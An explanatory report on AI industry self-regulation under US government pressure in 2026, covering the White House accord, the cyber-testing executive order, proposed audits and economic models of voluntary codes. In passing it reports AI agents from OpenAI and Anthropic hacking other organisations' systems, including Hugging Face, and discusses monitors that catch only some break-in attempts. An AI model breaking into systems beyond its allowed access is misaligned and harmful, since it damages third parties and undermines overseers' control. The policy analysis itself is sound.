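# Industry self-regulation of AI under government pressure: when collective codes help and when they replace rules

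## What is industry self-regulation under government pressure?

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry set, and sometimes enforce, rules for their own conduct. Governments often prompt it. Suppose several companies sell competing versions of a powerful new product, and a minister worries about accidents. Nobody in the ministry yet knows what a good safety test would be. The minister calls the chief executives to a meeting, asks them to agree on tests that each company will run before a launch, and mentions that some members of parliament want to write a bill. A few months later, the companies publish a joint set of tests. No law requires them to run the tests, and interest in the bill fades.

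The US government took a similar course in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left open the possibility of later regulation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Governments used this method in other industries long before AI. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile phone bill. According to the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), the wireless trade association then revised its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the FCC put its rule on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply.

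### The main terms

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a firm is not legally required to make. A *collective code* is a written set of rules or standards that several competing firms adopt together. Under *co-regulation*, industry writes the detailed rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners apply these labels inconsistently. The OECD places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation.

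The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) distinguished self-regulation from co-regulation more sharply. It defined self-regulation as firms or associations adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". Co-regulation starts with a legislative act that sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or trade unions, with reaching them. The difference matters most when an arrangement fails. A co-regulatory law can state in advance what happens if the parties do not comply, whereas legislators have to start a new proposal if a purely private code fails. The agreement also excluded both methods where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake".

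The *background threat* is the chance, as firms see it, that government will impose binding rules if firms do not act. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, says officials with regulatory power can convey this threat through any statement or action, public or private, that suggests they want a firm to change its conduct. Examples include a remark at a private meeting and a published draft rule, though formal steps such as hearings usually signal a firmer intention to regulate. A drawback of private threats is that outsiders cannot see what officials asked for or what they gave up in return.

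The words "as firms see it" matter in this definition because an explicit warning may still fail to change an industry's behaviour. McEntaggart and colleagues describe how the British government gave the companies that own and lease out pubs a deadline to improve their treatment of tenants. The companies missed it and again made no progress when given a second chance, so the government brought in statutory rules in 2016.

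### From a pledge to a private regulator

Self-regulatory arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge by one firm | The firm | The firm | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |
| Joint pledge | Several firms, often in talks with officials | Each firm reports on itself | Bad publicity and pressure from other signatories |
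| Code with published reporting | Firms or their trade association | Anyone who reads the reports | Criticism with evidence behind it; perhaps a revived threat of law |
| Code with outside audit | Firms or their trade association | An auditor from outside the firm | An adverse finding; loss of a certificate, if the code grants one |
| Code that a regulator approves | Industry drafts; the regulator accepts or refuses | The regulator or a body it recognises | Loss of approval; legal penalties where a statute backs the code |
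| Private body with legal power to punish | The body, within limits set by law | The body's inspectors, under a regulator's review | Fines, suspension or exclusion from the trade |

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. A pledge by a single firm can be demanding, but the firm can change it. Joint pledges share this weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined several sets of commitments by AI companies, including those the White House negotiated with them in 2023, and found that the companies were held to account only through self-reporting, without external verification.

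Separate and joint pledges can be hard to tell apart. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies should adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Each company would make the same promise independently.

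Public reporting lets outsiders compare what companies do with what they promised. In the bill-shock case, the FCC ran a website that tracked each wireless company's progress. When firms report on themselves, however, readers still have to trust them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how society might govern AI systems in use, concludes that some technical guarantees mean little unless an independent party certifies them. It adds that an industry consortium could fill this gap by setting up its own accredited laboratories or auditors.

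British egg producers regulated themselves in a similar way after the salmonella scares of the 1990s. Their Lion mark requires vaccination of hens, stricter hygiene and regular independent audits. McEntaggart and colleagues report that it covers around 85% of British eggs and has greatly reduced salmonella. But the research they reviewed found that outside monitors are more lenient when the firms they monitor pay them directly, when they face more competition and when they have a long relationship with those firms.

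When a regulator has to approve a code, firms lose sole control over its content. In Australia, the telecommunications industry drafts its own consumer codes, but it must consult the public, consumer groups and the competition authority before the regulator will register one. The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry helps write the technical standards and codes of practice that the Act relies on to turn broad legal requirements into concrete obligations, while public authorities handle enforcement. AI companies keep considerable discretion over how to interpret those obligations.

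The strongest arrangement gives legal powers to a *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994), a recommendation from ACUS, the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, describes this model. Congress or an agency delegates the power to enforce the law to the SRO, and the agency can still review the SRO's work and act independently. US stockbrokers answer to an SRO, while the US nuclear industry set up a private overseer that relied more on peer pressure.

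Real arrangements do not always fit one row of the table. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body cannot fine anyone, but it can refer an advertiser that ignores its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which has legal powers. The table is ordered by how hard a rule is to escape, not by how much the rule demands. One firm may promise more than any legislature would require, and an SRO may strictly enforce weak rules. Modest standards can even be justified, since small improvements by many firms may add up to more than large improvements by a few.

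### Frontier models, evaluations and audits

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People disagree about where the line falls. One common method sets a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often 10²⁶. This method has become less reliable. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A code that applied only above that threshold would miss some of the models that most concern governments.

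An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester might set a model a hundred programming tasks and count how many it completes, or place it in a simulated office and watch whether it ignores an instruction. *Pre-deployment testing* means the evaluations a company runs, or allows others to run, before releasing a model. The company usually publishes results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies the model and describes its abilities, the risks testers found and the safeguards in place. The company chooses what to include unless a law or a code specifies the contents.

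Evaluations go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so a code that lists particular tests may need frequent revision.

In an *external audit*, a body outside the company assesses whether the company's controls exist and work. Unlike an evaluation, which examines the model, an audit examines the organisation around it. An auditor would check, for example, whether a manager reads the test results before a launch and has the authority to postpone it. Because audits can differ greatly in depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out graded levels of assurance.

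How well outside review works depends largely on what the reviewers may see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it assessed the speed of research and was not an audit of controls. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers advance. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not check most of the reasons for them.

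### The cases for and against codes

Supporters' first argument for self-regulation is speed. A government that wants a binding rule has to gather evidence, consult, draft and often defend the result in court, and a fast-moving industry may have changed by then. Firms can agree on a code sooner and amend it more easily. They also know their own products better than officials do, and the OECD notes that companies may comply more willingly with rules they helped design. A code can also apply across borders where governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty.

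When regulators do not yet understand a technology, the realistic alternatives to regulation by threat may be a badly designed law or no rule at all. Álvarez Ugarte attributes this argument to the legal scholar Tim Wu, who defended such threats when uncertainty is high. Industry codes can also become the basis for later law. The US toy industry, for example, wrote a safety standard in 1976 that a federal agency later made mandatory. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, similarly welcomed the White House accord as a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left questions unanswered.

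Critics reply that the firms that know most about a danger also have the most to lose from strict rules about it. Companies with different interests must agree on a code, so its provisions tend towards what the least willing will accept. Codes often have no penalties, or penalties that apply only to members. From 1985 the US Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls, but it could discipline only its own members, and the government eventually replaced the scheme with a binding rule. Firms that stay outside a code may also *free ride* on those that comply, gaining from the industry's better reputation and the absence of a law while spending nothing on compliance.

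The most serious criticism of industry codes is that firms may adopt them to delay, weaken or prevent a law, a practice known as *forestalling*. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) warns that purely technical standards for AI would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". It still recommends accepting the companies' offer to develop standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable.

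A weak industry code does not always delay binding rules. In the early 1990s, US companies sold information and entertainment over the telephone and charged by the call, and tens of thousands of people received bills for services they had thought were free. Two trade associations that opposed regulation drew up a plan to require disclosure of charges and prohibit misleading advertising. Deception remained widespread, and in 1992 Congress ordered the FTC to write binding rules. People could see the plan's failure on their telephone bills. A weak code could delay a law for much longer if people had no such evidence of breaches.

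Examples alone cannot settle the debate over self-regulation. The OECD chose 23 case studies to illustrate how self-regulation can work, and most had not been independently evaluated. They show what codes can achieve but give little idea of how often they achieve it. An earlier OECD assessment, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, judged the environmental effectiveness of such approaches "often questionable".

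### What would have happened without the code

Firms' conduct may improve after they sign a code without the code having caused the improvement. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* describes a 1995 pledge by German industry associations to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% below 1987 levels by 2005. By 2000 they had met most of their commitments. Researchers had enough historical data on the cement industry to compare its progress with earlier trends. The industry was keeping its promise, but its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same annual rate under the pledge as over the previous two decades, so the pledge had changed very little.

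Another method compares participants with similar firms that did not join. Researchers who did this for Climate Wise, a voluntary US programme on greenhouse gases, found little or no effect on fuel use. This method can also mislead, because firms that volunteer may already differ from those that don't. Across the programmes that Resources reviewed, estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, and the energy-related ones were below 10%.

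Under government pressure, a code can leave the public worse off even if every firm keeps its word and behaves better than before, because a law might have passed without the code. Suppose, for illustration, that protection runs from 0 to 100, and that business as usual provides 20, the code 35 and a law 70. If the chance of a law without the code is one in two, expected protection without the code is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20, or 45. If the code reduces the chance of a law to one in ten, expected protection falls to 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 35, or 38.5.

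If the legislature had only a one-in-five chance of acting, however, expected protection without the code is 30, so the same code, at 38.5, is an improvement. People who agree about what a code contains can therefore disagree about its value because they disagree about how likely a good law was. A code that protects people during the years it takes to pass a law is useful even if the law later replaces it, but if the code delays the law by that long, it may remove more protection than it adds.

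A code *helps* when the public is better protected than it would have been without the code, and is a *substitute* when the public is less protected. This comparison takes into account both what firms would have done anyway and the law that might have passed.

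## What did the US government ask AI companies to write for themselves in 2026?

The White House accord of September 2026 asked each company to set up its own controls and hire someone from outside to check them. It followed months of argument about who should check advanced AI models before release. Officials had first designed a voluntary government testing scheme. Google DeepMind's chief executive had proposed a private regulator, and three leading companies had begun planning a standards body.

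### The June executive order

The White House almost issued its first plan in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that AI executives were invited to the Oval Office to watch President Trump sign an order. The White House then cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI "czar". Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the US lead over China.

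The draft was already mild. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft ruled out compulsory licences for new models, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. One change cut the government's maximum time with a new model from 90 days to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and cyber defence. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then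 decides whether a model is above the threshold.

The other was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was likely to be covered. The developer could then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

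This design suits the danger of cyberattacks better than other dangers. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help defenders fix those flaws if they get it first. Giving hospitals and banks early access does much less about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the threshold depended on cyber abilities, such a model could fall outside the framework entirely if it was only average at hacking.

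The order also gave officials no new power to stop a release. If the NSA found something alarming during its 30 days, it could warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait. The order stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Critics disagreed about how voluntary the scheme would be. Senator Bernie Sanders said it is "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", which assumes that companies could safely ignore the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, assumed they could not. He wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to influence other parts of AI development, including content. The order's text cannot settle the disagreement, because the pressure on a company depends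 on what officials say in private and what else they could do to it.

### A testing framework that outsiders could not read

Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Juan Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst who later welcomed the accord, criticised the scheme in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026). He objected that it was reportedly open only to invited companies, that outsiders did not know what the government was evaluating, and that nobody would publish the results. If testing is meant to reassure people that a model is safe to use, he argued, secret tests with secret results cannot do so.

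Londono also asked whether a company could still be held liable if it made a false claim about its model's safety, the government tested the model and let it pass, and the model then caused damage. The company might cite the government's approval in its defence, even though the public could not know what the government had checked. In that case, a voluntary scheme could leave injured people worse off than no scheme.

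There are good reasons to keep the test questions and the most sensitive findings secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and detailed results could show attackers what a model can do. But these reasons do not explain why the government would withhold the framework's basic terms, such as which companies take part, how long testing lasts and what officials do when a model's results are alarming.

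Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wanted to replace voluntary testing with a legal requirement. Its paper *Check Before Launch* acknowledges that most leading developers cooperate, but argues that voluntary review will not last. It proposes reviewing models before release and keeping those that fail off the market. The reviews could come from CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models (then called CAISI), or from private "independent verification organisations". Third Way considers CAISSI's $15 million budget too small for either option.

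The budget matters even to people who prefer voluntary testing. A government that cannot test models well has little basis for telling a company that its tests are inadequate, or for writing a sensible law if the companies' efforts fail.

### A private regulator and a standards body

In July, while officials were still working on the framework, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different kind of tester, a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. The new body would test frontier models for 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

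In a voluntary first phase, testers could learn which tests work before a law obliged anyone to pass them, and companies could correct bad tests without going to court. But once the voluntary body is running, legislators may feel less urgency about making it compulsory, and companies that dislike its tests can lobby against the change. Setting the date of the change by law at the outset would reduce the risk that the body stays voluntary.

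The administration considered creating something similar by executive order. A draft order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry reportedly stalled after objections from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first.

Those three companies are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a body that would set standards for frontier models. One dispute is whether SAFA should also test models. Writing a standard requires technical experts and a way of reaching agreement, while testing requires access to unreleased models, which companies may hesitate to give to a body their competitors have a say in. But if SAFA only writes standards, someone else will have to check whether its members meet them.

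Asking Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree first also leaves a gap, because even a strict agreement among them could leave a competitor free to release a model without the same tests. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had reportedly objected to the draft order, were not among the three.

### How the accord came about

The accord started with Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped to win them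 over. Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

Zuckerberg, who had opposed the May draft and reportedly objected to a joint regulator, wrote the first version of the accord that the president signed, so the terms did not come from the government alone. His role is consistent with wanting to forestall stricter rules, but also with believing that companies manage these risks better than officials do. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not meant to be the only thing the industry would ever do.

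The administration had its own reasons to want an agreement. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a national poll from mid-September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

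At the same time, the president depended on the industry in other ways. He wanted data centres built quickly, though many communities opposed them, and at the same meeting he promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to those communities. AI executives and investors had been among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord as OpenAI's president, and his wife had together given it $25 million. This gave the companies reason to doubt that the president would punish them with strict regulation if they did too little, though it does not prove that they received a gentler accord in return.

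### What the companies promised

Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI. Researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people.

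The text fills about one page. It begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

- **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
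- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

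Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm reviews the results, and a committee of the board hears from all of them. This structure lets an engineer who finds a problem, or an auditor who thinks managers are hiding one, report it to directors who did not build the product.

Financial auditors work to detailed public standards for how a company must record a sale or a debt. The accord has no equivalent. Its external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose a company sets up a monitor that catches half of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and regards that as good enough. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended. Two companies could therefore both receive clean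 reports while one was taking far greater risks.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If those meetings produce specific requirements, auditors will have firmer standards to check against. Until then, the accord is closer to a promise to have a system of checks than to a code that sets a level of safety.

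The reporting line also stays inside the company, with controllers, checkers and auditors all reporting to the board committee. Nothing in the four layers requires anyone to send a finding to the government or publish it. Directors may act on a worrying report, but customers, competitors and legislators may never learn that it exists.

### Signatures and legal force

Six people signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. This matters because both companies are large AI developers and sell the computing power that other developers depend on.

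Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Stan notes that it set no penalties or timetable. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the anger of the president, who had endorsed it.

The signatories did mention legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This helps people who want a law, because the companies will find it harder to argue later that such steps are unreasonable. But the signatories gave no date for legislation and named no event, such as a serious accident or a failed audit, that would lead to it. The phrase "these steps" also suggests a law requiring the same four layers, which would leave the companies free to decide how strict their controls should be.

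Other statements that day made the background threat of regulation look weak. Rugaber and colleagues report that at an event before the lunch, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development and said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. The vice president also said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). An executive who heard both speeches would have had little reason to expect this administration to impose binding rules soon. Pressure could still come from Congress, the states, the courts or a later president.

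### How people judged the accord

Supporters of the accord had different reasons for backing it. Sacks said on social media that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated this as mission accomplished. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Londono saw the document as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it aimed to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including freedom to invent better safety methods.

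Amodei, who has been one of the industry's most prominent advocates of slowing frontier development, signed but was more cautious. He too called the accord "a start", and he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". If Sacks is right that the companies have now done what was needed, Congress has little reason to act, whereas on Amodei's view the accord's value depends largely on what follows it.

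Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the harm, because the companies make unsafe decisions while the public suffers the results.

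Pascal points to a problem that better audits would not solve. If an auditor tells directors that a model needs another two months of work, the directors must still decide whether to wait, and the accord does not stop a competitor from launching in the meantime. The four layers would help more where a company's leaders do not know the risks they are taking than where they know the risks and accept them to keep up.

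Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or had promised to. For a company that already had an external evaluator and a safety team, signing may have changed little. The accord could still matter for the least careful signatory, which now has a public promise to keep, and it could make it harder for the others to abandon their existing practices when budgets or deadlines are tight.

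### The December deadlines

At the lunch, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force.

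On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. The White House then published a set of dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which fit the accord's four layers as follows.

| Layer of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
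| Internal checking team | Form the team | No further step |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | No further step |
| Board committee | No step | Aim to meet and review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to enforce through publicity. Before 3 December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still preparing. From January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each of the six whether it has hired an auditor and who it is. They can judge the roadmap directly, since the companies promised to announce it.

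But most of the deadlines are for setting up the checks, and none is for finishing an assessment. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every date in the table and still have no audit results a year later. The commitments also remain voluntary, and the wording on board meetings is even softer. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

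The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their controls. Auditors hired early could help spot gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who has helped write a standard is less independent when judging the result. The board committees may meet on the day the standards take effect or soon after. At that point, directors can check whether the company has written its rules and appointed its staff, but they will have little evidence of whether the controls stop a model from doing something dangerous.

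Under the September accord, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in its December statement the White House said that companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring requires continuing access to the model and the skill to test it, so it is a larger and more expensive job than auditing controls. A company that wanted to spend as little as possible could point to the September text and hire someone only to audit its controls.

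## Why would firms bind themselves, and when does that leave the public better off?

Six companies signed the White House accord even though it sets no penalties and the president promised on the day of the signing not to limit AI development. Economists have studied such choices mostly in environmental policy, where firms often promise to cut pollution further than the law requires.

Some voluntary effort is profitable, because a good record may help a firm win customers, attract investors and keep employees who care about the issue. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, measure effort from the point where a firm has already taken every profitable step. Effort beyond that point costs the firm money and needs another explanation.

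Conscience is one reason firms bind themselves. "The Benign Big Gun", a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), draws on fieldwork with inspectors and executives. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and said they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. Other managers talked about responsibility and did nothing, and the same person could behave well one month and badly the next.

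Under government pressure, firms also have a political motive. They may accept a moderate burden now to avoid a larger one that a law would impose.

### Bargaining under a threat

Segerson and Miceli modelled this motive in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an early version of their 1998 article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In their model, a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much the firm will cut its pollution, and the legislature may impose a cut if the talks fail. They found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The firm will generally agree to a larger cut when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

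Suppose, for example, that a safety effort of *a* costs a firm *a*². Each extra unit of effort then costs more than the one before, so going from 1 to 2 costs 3, while going from 9 to 10 costs 19. A law would require an effort of 10, at a cost of 100, and it passes with probability *p*. Without a law or a code, the firm makes no effort.

Without a code, the firm faces an expected cost of 100*p*, so it prefers a code when *a*² ≤ 100*p*, or *a* ≤ 10√*p*. The public can expect an effort of 10*p* without a code. If protection rises in proportion to effort, the public gains from any code with *a* > 10*p*. Because √*p* is larger than *p* when *p* is between 0 and 1, some codes benefit both sides unless the law is certain or impossible.

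| Chance of a law | The public gains if effort is above | The firm accepts effort up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.64 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

If a code requires an effort of 4 when the chance of a law is 0.25, the firm pays 16 for certain instead of an expected 25, and the public gets 4 instead of an expected 2.5. Both gain because the code avoids the last and most expensive units of effort that the law would have required.

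Where a code falls within the range depends on who has more bargaining power. A firm that writes the code alone has no reason to promise more than it needs to prevent a law. Officials may also settle for too little, because passing a law takes staff, evidence and political favours that they could use elsewhere. Fleckinger and Glachant include these demands in their model and find that the negotiated effort rises with the regulator's bargaining power. The first draft of the White House accord came from the head of one of the companies that would have to comply.

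Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when backed by a strong threat. She also reviews the disadvantages of relying on threats, including the serious one that the agreement itself may weaken the threat.

### When signing makes a law less likely

In the table, the chance of a law is the same whether or not the firm signs. In practice, signing may lower it, because legislators turn to other bills and campaigners find it harder to argue that a law is urgent.

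Suppose the firm signs a code that requires an effort of 4 when the chance of a law is 0.25, and the chance then drops to 0.04. Complying with the code costs 16, but breaking it now has an expected cost of only 4, so the firm will sustain an effort of at most 2. This is less than the 2.5 the public could have expected without a code.

A code therefore depends on the threat of a law continuing after firms sign. In this example, the public loses if the chance of a law after signing is less than the square of the chance before. A chance of 0.25 can fall to about 0.06 without the public losing, but a chance of 0.64 can fall only to about 0.41. The threat must stay strongest when the code replaces a law that was likely to pass.

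Firms may forestall a law by acting before officials do. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm first decides how much to do on its own. Officials then try to negotiate an agreement, and if that fails they decide how hard to push for a law. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, and the less effort officials will put into passing one. The firm can then hold out for a weaker agreement than if it had done nothing beforehand. Firms do this only when officials are tough negotiators, since weak ones would give them good terms anyway.

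The result reverses if officials can only legislate and cannot negotiate, and voluntary action then leaves the public better off. Officials could push for the law as hard as before, and if it failed, the public would still have the firm's early effort. After the September accord, the White House's next step was a set of voluntary deadlines in December. That loosely resembles the case where the public ends up worse off because another agreement follows, but the officials in the model want what is best for the public and would otherwise seek a law. The finding also depends on officials being able to change a law's chances of passing. If they can influence only how strict it is, early self-regulation makes no difference to the public.

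Firms may want to discourage consumers, as well as officials, from seeking regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must pay to organise before they can win a law. Suppose a campaign would certainly win a law requiring 10 units of protection, but would cost consumers the equivalent of 7 units. Their net gain would be 3, so a firm that voluntarily offers slightly more than 3 can persuade them not to campaign. That would cost the firm about 9, whereas complying with the law would cost it 100.

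These consumers are no worse off than if they had fought and won. But the firm could offer so little only because organising was so expensive. If the campaign had cost them 2, the firm would have had to offer 8, and if it had cost more than 10, the firm could have offered nothing. Groups that make it cheaper for people to organise can therefore improve a code without getting a law passed. Maxwell and colleagues, who used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, also found that firms released less toxic waste where membership had grown.

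Delay also weakens a threat, because firms usually give a future cost less weight than the same cost today. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that the only punishment for breaking an agreement is a law passed later. If a firm facing a 0.25 chance of a law counts the later penalty at 64% of its value, the expected cost falls from 25 to 16, and the most effort the firm will keep up falls from 5 to 4.

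Glachant also concludes that if signing postpones the law, a firm gains by signing any agreement, however strict, because it can break the agreement and still face the law later than it otherwise would. Strict terms are therefore poor evidence that the signatories intend to comply.

### Sanctions that officials would actually use

A government that wants a code to last needs a threat that firms will still believe a year after signing. Ayres and Braithwaite explain why a single drastic power makes a poor threat. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it can do so only for extraordinary offences, because the public would find it excessive for anything else. Broadcasters know this, so they can safely ignore the regulator on smaller matters.

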